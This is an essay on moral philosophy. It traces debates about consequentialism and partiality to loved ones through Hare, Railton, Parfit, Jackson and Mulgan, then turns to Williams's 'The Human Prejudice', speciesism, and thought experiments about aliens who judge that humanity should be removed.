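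He is right that Williams cannot treat every gap of this kind as a fault in a theory. But a truthful person who accepts Williams's account does not have to believe that truthfulness matters only for its consequences. She may decide to lie when telling the truth would do more harm than good, and still count the fact that it is a lie as a reason against it. Smyth thinks the only remedy open to Williams was the practical one of going back to living by one's commitments and refusing to see them as justified only by a higher theory. A utilitarian can do the first, but she cannot do the second without giving up the claim that only the general good is basic.

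## 1984: Consequentialists who do not reason as consequentialists

The solicitor with the envelope gets into difficulty because he asks whether keeping his promise will do the most good. Many consequentialists think that people should seldom ask this, and that they can say so without weakening their theory. They separate a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. Even if the right act is always the one with the best outcome, whether people do more right acts by trying to identify them is a separate and largely psychological question.

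A man who wants to fall asleep will not manage it by checking every few minutes whether he has. Sidgwick made a similar point about ethics when he wrote that the end which supplies the criterion of right action need not always be the end at which people consciously aim. When Williams attacked Government House utilitarianism, he was partly attacking one use of this distinction, in which a few people know the criterion and the rest follow a procedure for deciding what to do. Hare, Peter Railton and Derek Parfit wanted to show that the same person could know the criterion and follow the procedure.

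### Hare's two levels

Hare (1981) distinguished intuitive from critical thinking in *Moral Thinking*. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that most of them learned as children, such as keeping promises and looking after their own families. At the critical level, a person tries to understand everyone's situation fully and give their preferences the same weight as her own, which Hare thought would lead her to utilitarian conclusions. She uses critical thinking to choose which principles to live by and teach, and to decide what to do when they conflict.

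In Hare's chapter "The Archangel and the Prole", the archangel knows everything relevant and has no bias, so he can think critically about every choice. The prole cannot think critically and has to rely on principles learned from others. Real people fall somewhere between the two. If a woman has promised to collect her neighbour's son from swimming and then sees a cyclist knocked off his bike, she has to think about whether keeping the promise or helping the cyclist matters more. If she merely notices that she would get more done by staying at home, she should collect the boy without reopening the question, because she is tired, has an interest in the answer, and doesn't know everything relevant.

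The two levels also allow utilitarians to be glad that Jim recoils from killing and still say that his recoil, formed for ordinary circumstances, is weak evidence about what to do in very strange ones. Williams would answer that on this view Jim still treats his horror as a useful product of his upbringing. Railton uses the example of a marriage to try to describe someone who can think about the value of his attachments without treating them this way.

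### Two husbands

Railton's (1984) *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* begins with John, whom everyone considers a model husband. When a friend praises his devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so. He knows better than anyone what Anne needs, and he is so fond of her that helping her is no great burden. Railton thinks Anne might reasonably be hurt by this. John does love her, but he talks as if she were the person for whom his efforts happen to do the most good.

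Railton pairs John with Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through months of depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it after all she had done, and that it was the least she could do. Helen is appealing to duty and fairness, not to maximizing anything, yet Lisa may find her answer just as chilling. So other moral theories can also estrange people from their affections.

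Juan is also a model husband. Asked why he does so much for his wife, he says, "I love Linda. I even like her." When his friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was in greatest need. He adds that one can't always put one's family first, and that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out.

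Juan gives this impartial defence only when somebody asks for it. Ordinarily he acts for Linda's sake. But he would try to live differently if he came to think he could not defend his way of life morally. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition, and it has the same form as Marcia Baron's Kantian answer to Stocker, with the general good in place of duty.

Railton uses Juan to separate two views that critics had often confused. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to determine which act would do the most good and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person arrives at it. A sophisticated consequentialist aims to live a life that meets the objective standard and uses whatever ways of thinking serve that aim, which often will not involve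 calculation. Railton's example is a timid employee who knows that he will lose his nerve if he stops to consider whether to ask for a raise.

One may doubt that anyone can care about a person for her own sake if that care is conditional. Railton answers with the example of a tennis player obsessed with winning. His coach tells him that he will win more if he thinks less about winning and becomes absorbed in the game. He follows the advice and comes to love playing. He knows he would have dropped the new approach if his results had got worse, but his love of the game is real. Railton also points out that caring about something for its own sake does not mean putting it above everything else. If it did, nobody could care in this way about both a spouse and a child, since only one could come first.

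The second point seems right, but the tennis player can tell from his results after a month whether the advice worked, while Juan has no way to check whether his marriage, as he conducts it, leaves the world better than a less absorbing one would. His defence shows that a world with close relationships is better than one without them, but not that he should spend as much on his own relationships as he does, and he has an obvious motive for not looking into it. Railton himself suspects that many people avoid such questions because they fear that their lives would not stand up to much scrutiny.

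### The best character and the wrong act

Juan and Linda live in different cities and usually see each other every other week. One week she seems low, and he decides to make an extra trip. The fare would pay Oxfam to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Suppose Juan knows that the well would do more good, even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt, but goes to see her anyway.

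Railton says that Juan acts wrongly but may still have the character he ought to have. To have sent the cheque, Juan would have had to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman can have either of two characters. If she is loving, her life will do 100 units of good. On five occasions her love will lead her to favour someone close to her when another act would have done 1 unit more, so she will forgo 5 units. If she calculates constantly, she will never knowingly forgo anything, but she will be exhausted, other people will not trust her, and she will do only 80 units of good. To reach 105, she would have to be just as loving but make an exception on each of the five occasions. Suppose that no one can do this reliably, because someone always watching for exceptions would not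 love people in that way. Her choice is therefore between 100 and 80, so she should be loving. But on each of the five occasions she could have done something better, so by the consequentialist criterion she acts wrongly five times.

The argument fails if her love leads her to forgo too much good. If she forwent 30 units instead of 5, her life would do 75 units of good, and she ought to be the calculating sort of person. With these figures, the loving character is better only if she forgoes fewer than 25 units because of it.

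Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reached similar conclusions by asking what would happen if everyone were a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. Much happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people or wanting to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also deceive themselves, because someone who wants another person dead will find it easy to believe that the death would be for the best. So a world of pure do-gooders who always chose the best act available might still be worse than one in which people had certain other motives.

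If so, consequentialism is what Parfit calls indirectly self-defeating, meaning that people achieve its aim less well if they are all disposed to pursue it. He denies that this refutes the theory. Consequentialists judge motives by their results, as they judge everything else, so they can consistently say that people should not all be pure do-gooders. Smith, in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, thinks that the complaint about family and friends is best understood as accusing consequentialism of this sort of self-defeat. If enough people acted only to maximize impartial value, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living. This turns Williams's point about ground projects into a prediction of bad results, which a consequentialist can accept while telling people to keep their projects.

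Parfit's example is a mother called Clare, who can give either some benefit to her child or much greater benefits to a stranger. She loves her child, so she helps him. As a consequentialist, she believes that she has acted wrongly, but she also believes that it would be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, since parents who love their children do more good on the whole. Parfit calls her act blameless wrongdoing. In her words, "it is the act and not the agent that is immoral", and she need not feel remorse or resolve to do better next time.

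Parfit argues that people can be right to acquire and keep a disposition but wrong to act on it, so Clare can be wrong to act on this love even if she ought to have it. He illustrates this with a story about a man in public life. An old enemy threatens to kill the man's children unless he lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man ought to agree, although he can foresee that the enemy will use the film to blackmail him into minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. He also ought not to escape the temptation by abandoning his career, because the enemy threatens to kill the children if he does. Yet he still acts wrongly when he helps with the crimes merely to protect his reputation.

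The mother at the pharmacy may not be satisfied with this, because she thinks that the boy's being her son is a good reason to buy him the last bottle. Parfit excuses her by saying that she has done the wrong thing from a motive she is right to have. But Williams asked whether her reason is a good one, and Parfit's consequentialist still gives the same answer to that question.

### Whether the sums favour the people nearby

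In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Frank Jackson (1991) argues that people who favour those close to them are often doing the right thing and do not need an excuse. He says that consequentialists should judge an act by the results the person can expect, and that people can usually predict the effects of their acts better for those they know well.

An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a father has a free Saturday. He knows exactly what his daughter misunderstands about fractions and has an 80 per cent chance of doing her 10 units of good, so the expected value of helping her is 8. A boy across town needs help more and would gain 20 units from it, but the father has never met him and has only a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, so the expected value of trying to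 help him is 6. The father should help his daughter, and he can reach that conclusion without giving her good any extra weight.

This is a good reason for parents to teach their own children fractions, but when they are giving money it is no stronger than Sidgwick's case for looking after one's own household. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, finds it fairly obvious that the best aid agencies do more good with a donation than prosperous people can do close to home. The father may know nothing about the village, but the people digging the well know it. Jackson's argument also makes the father's partiality depend on what he knows. If a tutor gave him an accurate account of the boy's difficulties, he might have to change his plans for Saturday.

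Mulgan also doubts that blameless wrongdoing excuses much of what well-off people do. He imagines a woman called Affluent, who already gives a good deal to charity. She can afford either another donation to an aid organization or music lessons for her children, but not both. She pays for the lessons out of love for her children, though she knows that the charity would do far more good with the money.

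Affluent looks much like Clare, but may not have the best motives available to her. If she cared about everyone equally, she would give large sums year after year, and the good this did might greatly outweigh what her children and friends lost. Parfit's second story about Clare, in which she saves her child's life instead of the lives of several strangers, does not help Affluent either. He thinks it might have been better if Clare had never loved her child, but she had no reason to expect such a choice and could not have stopped loving her child in time to save the strangers. Affluent, however, has known for years that charities would keep asking for money.

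Parfit accepts that the theory can be this severe. It might be a disaster if everyone became a pure do-gooder, but most people will go on loving their families and giving little away. Given that, one more person might do the most good by avoiding close ties and working to relieve suffering. The argument that love has good results is therefore more convincing for people in general than for any particular person who can afford to give.

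Railton replies that how much morality disrupts people's lives depends on how the world is arranged. In a country without organized disaster relief, everyone may have to drop what they are doing when a flood comes. Where a good public service exists, volunteers who rush to the scene mostly get in the way. He concludes that consequentialists should often support better institutions instead of trying to save the world individually. He also warns against protecting existing projects too firmly, since many men had built their lives around arrangements that women's demands for equality disrupted. These are fair points, but they leave open what Affluent should do before the institutions exist.

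### The friend who would leave

Linda might accept everything Juan says about his motives and still be troubled by his counterfactual condition. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton was wrong to focus on what moves a consequentialist within a friendship. They locate the problem in the friendship's governing conditions, which include the terms on which a person would end it. Suppose that a man chats warmly with his barber every month and never thinks about the price while he is in the chair. If he would go elsewhere as soon as a haircut cost £2 more, the two of them are not friends. On this view, a consequentialist isn't a real friend either, because he is always ready to end a friendship if it no longer does the most good.

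A consequentialist can reply that this readiness would itself have bad results. If real friendships are worth having, and nobody can have them while being prepared to drop a friend whenever someone needier appears, then she should be disposed to stand by her friends even when a particular friendship is no longer for the best. Railton's condition then applies to the disposition as a whole, so she would try to change it only if being such a loyal friend ceased to be the best way for her to live. Juan's extra trip already fits this description, because he goes to see Linda knowing that the well would do more good.

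This answers the charge that consequentialists would make unreliable friends. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, goes further, claiming that the theory encourages its reasonable adherents to be tremendously good friends. But the condition remains. Suppose somebody proved to Juan that people with his talents do more good if they live alone. His character would keep him from leaving Linda that evening, but he would think he had a reason to start becoming the sort of man who would leave her, and Linda might find that hard to forgive.

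Juan could point out that ordinary love has conditions too. Many people would leave a husband who turned out to be a torturer, and nobody thinks less of their love. Railton says that critics must show that the particular conditions on Juan's love would destroy his marriage, especially since those conditions come from his moral character, which may be part of what Linda loves. But a wife who leaves a torturer does so because of something about him, whereas Juan might have to distance himself from Linda because of how much good a well would do, and she could do nothing to prevent it. How much this should worry her depends on how likely it is, and for a couple with money to spare it may not be very unlikely.

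### A theory that nobody should believe

If people sometimes do more good by not thinking as consequentialists, they might do more good still by not believing consequentialism. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standard, everyone ought to stop believing it. Perhaps people steal less when they think theft is wrong in itself than when they think it is wrong only because of its effects. If the same were true of most other wrongs, consequentialists would have to persuade everyone, including themselves, to believe something closer to ordinary morality. Parfit imagines that they might all undergo hypnosis, bring up their children differently, and hide the evidence from future historians.

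Williams thought that a theory that led people to abandon it so completely would no longer determine anything about how they think. Parfit answers that it would have determined a good deal, because people would hold their new beliefs as a result of having once accepted the theory, and those beliefs would produce the best possible outcome. Railton makes a similar point with an all-knowing demon who torments human beings whenever they fail to reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have a strong reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase every memory of their old view. He thinks this would not make consequentialism false, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it in their circumstances.

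Railton, like de Lazari-Radek and Singer after him, rejects the condition that moral principles must be public. He thinks it begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts the teaching of a moral theory from being judged by its results. Parfit is more cautious. He thinks if moral theories can be true in a straightforward way, one of them could be true even though nobody ought to believe it. But if morality is something people construct together, a theory they could not openly share would fail as a morality. He does not choose between these views.

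He has a practical reason to doubt that consequentialism would efface itself entirely. People who had forgotten why they adopted their new morality would not notice if it later became dangerous, for instance by making nuclear war more likely. A few people should therefore go on believing consequentialism and keep proof that the others had deliberately changed their own moral beliefs, to use in an emergency.

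Reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, Williams praised Parfit's treatment of self-defeating theories as very subtle, but thought that he did not go far enough in explaining what authority a theory has. The demon case gives a reason to ask about this authority, because a criterion that no human being should ever think in terms of would not guide anyone's practical reasoning, even if it were correct. Railton and Parfit may have shown that such a theory could still be true. But this gives little support to Sidgwick's claim that a rational being is bound to aim at the general good, since in the demon's world nobody should aim at it.

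### Loyalty to humanity

Railton counts group loyalties among the things that do most to make life worthwhile, and he mentions a patriot's commitment to his country as one that hardly depends on anything else. Loyalty to humanity may be similarly valuable. People who feel it plant forests that will mature after their deaths, and are slow to sacrifice a few villages for a grand plan. If the best human characters include this loyalty, people who have such characters would vote no in the midwife's vote on whether to die out peacefully and make way for better successors. A consequentialist would then have recommended a trait that leads people to reject what she considers the best outcome.

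She is not contradicting herself, any more than she is when she approves of Clare's love and calls Clare's act wrong. But the stakes here may be far higher than music lessons or a well. Suppose that loyalty to humanity does 20 units more good over the whole of history than the best alternative trait, except that it would lose 1,000 units if people ever had the chance to make way for better successors. If the probability of their having that chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10 units, and people should be loyal. At 1 in 10 the expected loss is 100, and they should not. The expected loss equals the benefit at 1 in 50. So a consequentialist's support for loyalty would weaken as people became more likely to get the chance that loyalty is supposed to make them refuse.

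It also matters how much warning people have. If the choice came suddenly, loyal people would be in the position of Clare when she saves her child and lets the strangers die, because they could not have foreseen it or changed their feelings in time. If they had fifty years' notice, they would be more like Affluent, and a consequentialist might tell them to bring up their children to care less about humanity. Those children would lose whatever good the loyalty does, and if the choice never came, the loss would bring no benefit.

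She might instead recommend a loyalty that sometimes gives way. Parfit thinks that people should be strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that a killing would be for the best, because they so easily deceive themselves. The disposition should give way only when they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. People who want humanity to make way for something else may deceive themselves too, so there is a similar case for a loyalty that people would not abandon for small or doubtful gains. It would offer less protection against people who sincerely claim that the gain would be enormous, who are also the people most likely to propose replacement.

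The recommendation also does not give loyal people the justification they may want. The midwife who votes against humanity's replacement believes that she is right to do so. If she turns to a consequentialist for support, he may tell her that her vote was wrong but that it is good that there are people like her. In a note at the end of his essay, Railton concedes that doing right may not be reasonable from someone's standpoint if it would mean going against a person or project that they could not go against "without devastating the self". If the midwife's attachment to humanity goes that deep, Railton could call her vote wrong and still allow that it was the most reasonable thing for her to do. Williams would say something close to this about her reasons, but he would not have agreed that her vote was wrong just because another vote would have had a better outcome.

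## 2006: "The Human Prejudice" and the benevolent aliens

A consequentialist can approve of the midwife's loyalty to humanity while thinking that her vote was wrong. Williams tried to give that loyalty a stronger defence in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. The title is his ironic name for giving human beings special consideration because they are human, which critics call speciesism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the word dates from the 1970s, and Peter Singer popularised it, defining it as a prejudice in favour of one's own species. Only a minority of ethicists, Williams among them, have openly defended speciesism. His essay ends with wise and kindly aliens who conclude that things would go better without us.

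### Importance to the universe and importance to us

Williams writes that most Renaissance thinkers believed human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Admirers of humanity thought us the most perfect of creatures, and even Luther, who thought us wretched, believed that our fall was of the greatest concern to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made a similar assumption when he dwelt on how small and brief human life is beside the vastness of space. Anyone who concludes from this that human activities are absurd assumes there is a cosmic scale on which they score close to zero. Williams thinks there is no such scale, so human activities can't score high or low on it.

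If so, they can matter only from a point of view that somebody has, and for now ours is the only one available. Critics may suspect that anyone who puts humans first secretly believes that humans are more important in absolute terms. Williams replies that such a person need only believe that humans are more important *to us*, which is hardly surprising.

By this argument, neither defenders of humanity nor advocates of replacing us with better beings can claim that the universe would be better off with the outcome they favor.

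Many utilitarians will answer that their view does not depend on the universe caring about anything. When a child burns her hand, the pain is bad for her, and equal pains can be equally bad without some observer adding them up. Sidgwick himself added "if I may say so" when he spoke of the universe's point of view. So Williams's argument has little force against someone who starts from harm to particular beings, but it has more against someone who says that we should make way for happier beings who do not exist yet. Nobody would suffer from the absence of those beings, so the advocate has to say that a world containing them is simply better.

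### "It's a human being"

When a fire crew hears that people are trapped in a building, they send everything they have without asking how clever the people are. "There are human beings in there" is reason enough. Singer objects that this reason is no better than "because he's white" or "because he's male", and that anyone who favours a group must give a further reason.

Williams answers that racists and sexists have seldom appealed to race or sex alone. At first they simply discriminated, among like-minded people who did not ask why. When they later had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually and morally weak. These claims had roughly the right form to be reasons, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the system going.

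Special concern for human beings is different because people profess it openly and rarely support it with anything else. Humans have languages, literatures and technologies that other animals lack, but Williams cannot see what these have to do with our eating some other animals and not one another. Saying that it is simply better for creatures with literature to flourish brings back the cosmic scale. He adds that if that scale measured how spectacularly a species had evolved, insects might rank above us.

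Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, calls the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu's reply the most thorough attack on Williams's argument. Savulescu points out that the structural difference between racism and the human prejudice is a historical accident. A racist could drop the bad science and just say "he's white", and his racism would then have the same structure as the human prejudice. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that he explicitly allowed that the difference might not clear the human prejudice of the charge. Grau is right about Williams, but a racist who gave up his bad reasons would be no better for it, so the absence of such reasons cannot be what makes concern for humans respectable.

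Williams's other difference is harder to dismiss. Animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only moral question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how to treat them would already be prejudiced, since they have their own views about how he and they should live together. Oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, but animals will always depend on human trustees. Singer could accept all this and add that a pig's inability to complain is no reason to give its pain less weight.

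The comparison with racism is a weaker argument than its popularity suggests. Kagan (2016) writes in *What's wrong with speciesism?* that he long found it compelling but came to think that Singer had not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, because many philosophers found Kagan's deeply unsatisfactory. Speciesism could still be wrong even if it is not a prejudice.

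### Why self-awareness and not humanity?

Singer proposes that killing is especially serious when the victim is a person, meaning a being aware of itself as existing over time, whatever its species. He applies this test to each individual, so a newborn baby does not pass it, and neither does someone with very advanced dementia.

Williams asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. If the answer is that we prize self-awareness, then we also prize human beings, and treat them differently from other creatures in much of what we are prepared to do. If the answer is that the world is better for containing self-aware creatures, it relies on the cosmic scale again. Singer himself would answer that persons can suffer in special ways. As Grau puts it, people who care about personhood have no firmer foundation than people who care about humanity, so they should be less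 eager to correct them.

Savulescu claims that personhood is what most of us really care about, and he cites the practice of disconnecting feeding tubes from people with severe brain damage. Grau doubts that this practice shows we do not value their lives. He also mentions Cora Diamond's example that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no self-awareness or rationality, yet people treat it as the body of a human being.

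Much of the appeal of the human prejudice comes from the people whom Singer's test leaves out, such as a daughter who will never speak but whose family does not think of her as a borderline case. *Humanism* (2019) argues that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack, and that those born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth.

Kagan suggests a way to include her without appealing to species as such. He thinks most of us are "modal personists" rather than speciesists, meaning that we give special weight to anyone who is a person or could have been one. He is not confident that this view can be defended. But if he has described people correctly, "it's a human being" is usually shorthand for something else, and intelligent aliens would qualify for the same concern as we do.

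### The observer who feels everything

Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and is equally concerned about everyone. We feel most for those nearest to us, and we are supposed to correct this bias by asking how things look to the observer.

Williams doubts that any of us can work out what to do from the observer's view. Predators cause much of the suffering that the observer would see, so perhaps we should police nature. Utilitarians usually reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams thinks this is a weak substitute for what people really think, which is that the idea is crazy. But the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, is inclined to accept that we have reason to want carnivorous species to die out, if we could bring this about with little sacrifice.

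Williams's main objection is that taking up the observer's standpoint would be "an unendurable nightmare". To remove all bias, we would have to find every creature's suffering as vivid as our own, and as closely connected with our reasons for action. Even for a few seconds, that would mean taking on every burn and broken leg, every famine, and the pain of every animal being eaten alive. He thinks that if we had an adequate idea of this suffering and really let it guide us, we would annihilate the planet, along with any others like it.

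Singer and Savulescu both reply that this applies only to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering but need not promote happiness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world contains 1,000 units of happiness and 400 of suffering. A negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, which destroying the world would reduce to zero. Singer counts both, so by his count destroying it would lose a net 600 units of happiness. He says only an extreme pessimist would expect an ideal observer to want the planet destroyed.

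Grau thinks they have missed the point. Williams surely knew that Singer was not a negative utilitarian, and used the simplest version of the observer because he thought the objection applied to every version. An observer at all like us would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would hardly console him. Grau compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make everyone happy, and Alyosha says he would not.

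Williams has not shown that Singer's observer would choose annihilation. Grau makes it believable that nobody could take on the world's pain and stay sane, but what a person would do in torment is poor evidence of what would be best. A man with a kidney stone may beg his friends to shoot him, and they are right to drive him to hospital instead. Most of the people whose pain the observer feels want to go on living, and he would have to feel that too. Alyosha refuses to accept happiness that depends on a child's agony, whereas someone who destroyed the world would kill the child along with everyone else.

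Williams's argument still raises a problem for the observer model. Utilitarians introduced the observer as someone with our own sympathies, freed from their narrowness. If they now say that he only registers how much suffering there is and does not feel it, they need a different explanation of why his verdicts should guide us. Williams thinks that people can extend their concern to animals without appealing to such an observer, since that concern is already part of what we mean by "humane".

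Savulescu cites Singer as someone who manages, if imperfectly, to care about all suffering. Grau replies that acknowledging a duty to care equally is far from caring equally. Grau is right, but Sidgwick's maxim of benevolence does not require equal feeling, and a person can follow it while working from statistics.

### Kind neighbours, managers and judges

People have never had to deal with another species that can argue with them. Williams imagines that intelligent aliens arrive, and deals briefly with the easy cases. If they want to eat us, it would be crazy to debate whether they have a right to, and we should defend ourselves. If they want to help us in ways we can recognise as help, we should let them.

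Williams then supposes that the visitors are kind but revolting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and that they want to live in close contact with us. A philosopher may remind everyone that kindness is morally significant and ugliness is not. Williams asks what we should say if we could never get used to them, and if they also hoped, peacefully, to make the world more disgusting by our standards.

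In a harder case, the aliens are reasonably good-looking, very benevolent, and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that such societies become unstable when their members are too attached to their own species or culture. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities, which might include football rivalries, pilgrimages and most patriotic songs. Nobody would die, and perhaps nobody would mind the changes afterwards.

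Finally, Williams imagines aliens who are fair-minded and far-sighted, know our history thoroughly, and judge that our prejudices cannot be reformed. They believe things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone.

Human beings would disagree about how to respond. Williams calls those who would go along with the aliens "collaborators" and those who would not "resisters", and he expects to find the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity". He compares them to Basques who resist assimilation. Loyalty to one's own people and loyalty to one's own species are both ethical concepts, though "Basque" itself is not. He thinks that we already have the concept of loyalty to our species, and that the fire crew acts on it. We seldom need to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to *its* species in reply.

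The collaborators can appeal to principles they share with the aliens, but Williams does not think these principles must favour them. Perhaps the two species are too different to live together, and the shared principles support no more than a non-aggression pact. But if the species have to live together, the principles might not even require the aliens to tolerate human peculiarities. Anyone who had agreed to be bound by those principles alone would then have to give the peculiarities up.

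The same reasoning could lead a collaborator to accept the removal of humanity itself. Williams says that philosophers who shared the wise aliens' principles might agree to this, though he does not claim that they would have to, or that the aliens would really decide on it. If the philosophers were reluctant, he says, they could not be sure that their reluctance was not one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

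### A question that anyone can ask

The question is awkward for anyone who holds that every human attachment needs an impartial justification, because they must accept that the justification might fail. It does not show that the aliens are mistaken, or that loyalty to humanity outweighs whatever they hope to achieve.

Singer accepted the challenge in his 2009 reply, which Grau quotes. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if that were so, he said, the right and courageous thing would be to reject our "tribal instincts" and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He listed species alongside tribe, country, race and religion. He later supported his suspicion of instinct with evolutionary arguments.

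The list suggests a serious objection: members of any dominant race could ask Williams's question and find it just as stirring. If a white shopkeeper in Alabama in 1960 had started serving black customers at the same counter as everyone else, his neighbours might have asked him which side he was on. They too would have been appealing to loyalty, and he ought to have ignored them.

*The Human Prejudice* partly anticipates this. Williams warns of the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty. He observes that critical people tend to oppose such loyalty in dominant groups but favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, though he does not pursue the reason. In his alien stories humans are the weaker side, which may be why the resisters are so appealing.

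We can test this by reversing the roles. Suppose human ships reach a planet whose inhabitants are intelligent but poorly armed and constantly at war. A panel of fair-minded human judges concludes that the planet will never be at peace until its inhabitants are gone. When one of the settlers objects, the others ask her which side she is on. If loyalty to one's species were enough to justify resistance on Earth, it would support the settlers equally here. Most people would want her to side with the inhabitants.

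So loyalty cannot settle what outsiders are owed. The reversal also suggests that much of what seems wrong in Williams's last case has little to do with humanity. Powerful strangers propose to get rid of people without their consent, and the inhabitants of the other planet could make the same complaint. Someone who believes that no rational being may be killed for the benefit of others can resist the judges on that principle, which applies to every species. Utilitarians cannot use it and would have to dispute the judges' predictions.

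Such a principle does not help the midwife, because the plan she votes on kills nobody. To justify objecting to the plan even though the successors would be happier, she may need something like loyalty to humanity. The complaint about outsiders also applies less to her than to the settlers, at least if the successors do not exist yet and her vote takes nothing from them.

Savulescu offers another defense of resistance, which is that self-interest is an independent source of reasons. On his view, a person might have most reason to fight the aliens even if morality required surrender, much as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a universal moralist could justify resistance *morally*. Many resisters would also be motivated by something other than self-interest. A woman of ninety with a month to live might join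 the fight for the sake of people she will never meet.

Singer's position at the time was milder than his talk of courage suggests. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Peter Singer Under Fire*, he admitted elsewhere in the same volume that people may not be rationally required to act morally. If so, a resister need not be irrational. Singer described a woman called Helen who gives away a lot of money but spends more on hiking trips than she could justify impartially, and he thought she could still take satisfaction in what she gives.

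### A moderate speciesism

Savulescu also argues, at least six times by Grau's count, that species membership is arbitrary because it consists only in having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. He imagines that we discover half of the human population is made of silicon, not carbon. He concludes that species cannot be what matters to us, because we would probably not be very bothered by this discovery.

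Grau replies that this shows only that the *biologist's* idea of a species has no moral weight. People recognised one another as human long before anyone had heard of chromosomes, and in that everyday sense the silicon half, who have been our teachers and in-laws, would be human too. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it makes the boundary of humanity less definite. If being made of carbon does not matter, then beings who grew up among us and carried on our quarrels and jokes might also count as human. If they outlived us, someone loyal to humanity in Grau's sense might not see that as the end of what she cares about.

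Grau claims only that being human can count as one moral consideration among others, and does not try to say when it counts or how much. He does not want to excuse cruelty to animals, finds the case for vegetarianism compelling, and allows that a nonhuman animal might sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. *Slandering Speciesism* makes the related point that people have traditionally thought being human is enough to give someone our moral status, but never that it is necessary. Audiences readily accept the alien customers in a *Star Wars* cantina as their moral equals, for example.

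This makes the human prejudice much less like racism. A father who buys his own daughter a bicycle does not think the girl next door has fewer rights. Similarly, a moderate speciesist can accept that aliens are our equals, refuse to wrong them, and still care more about what happens to human beings. The shopkeeper's neighbours, by contrast, were demanding that he go on denying other people what he owed them.

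But because Grau leaves open how much weight humanity carries, he cannot say how much good the aliens would have to offer before the resisters ought to give in. Savulescu seems willing at times to allow a little partiality towards humans, but still concludes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau traces the disagreement to a difference of sensibility. When a moral theory implies that we should consent to our own removal, Singer accepts the implication, while Williams takes it as a sign that the theory has gone wrong. Grau doubts that argument will fully reconcile them, and admits that saying so puts him on Williams's side.

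Williams ends by warning that people who try to justify every aspect of humanity before some higher court will deceive themselves if they think they have succeeded, and hate themselves if they see that they never will. This does not necessarily describe the collaborators. A man who gives up his seat in a lifeboat may do so because he thinks the other passengers matter as much as he does, not because he hates himself. But he gives up only his own seat, while the collaborators would also give up everyone else's.

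## 2011 to 2018: Attachment as a reason to want humanity to continue

Williams asked people which side they were on but said little about why anyone would be on humanity's. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) suggests that much of what people do matters to them only because they expect others to live after them. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death, since he does not believe that people survive their own deaths. In 1982 he had defended a permission to favour one's own projects, and in these lectures he asks what such projects depend on. The lectures were the basis of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013).

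### An asteroid and a world without births

Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal life span but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He expects few people to say that this doesn't matter because they won't be there. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences. He also expects few to weigh the suffering that would stop against the happiness that would be lost before deciding whether to mind, and he infers that people don't care only about getting the best outcome. This second inference is weaker, because a consequentialist can say that the reaction is a quick judgment about outcomes, like the alarm of a man who sees his house on fire. Scheffler finds this reply implausible but does not argue against it.

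He then asks what people would do with the rest of their lives. A cancer researcher would probably lose heart, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help patients only briefly before the asteroid came. Yet she works happily now, knowing that she may well die before her research helps anyone. The prospect of everyone else's death would therefore make her work seem pointless in a way that the prospect of her own does not. People who reform institutions or reinforce buildings against earthquakes would probably lose heart too, and few people would want children who were bound to die within a month of their parents.

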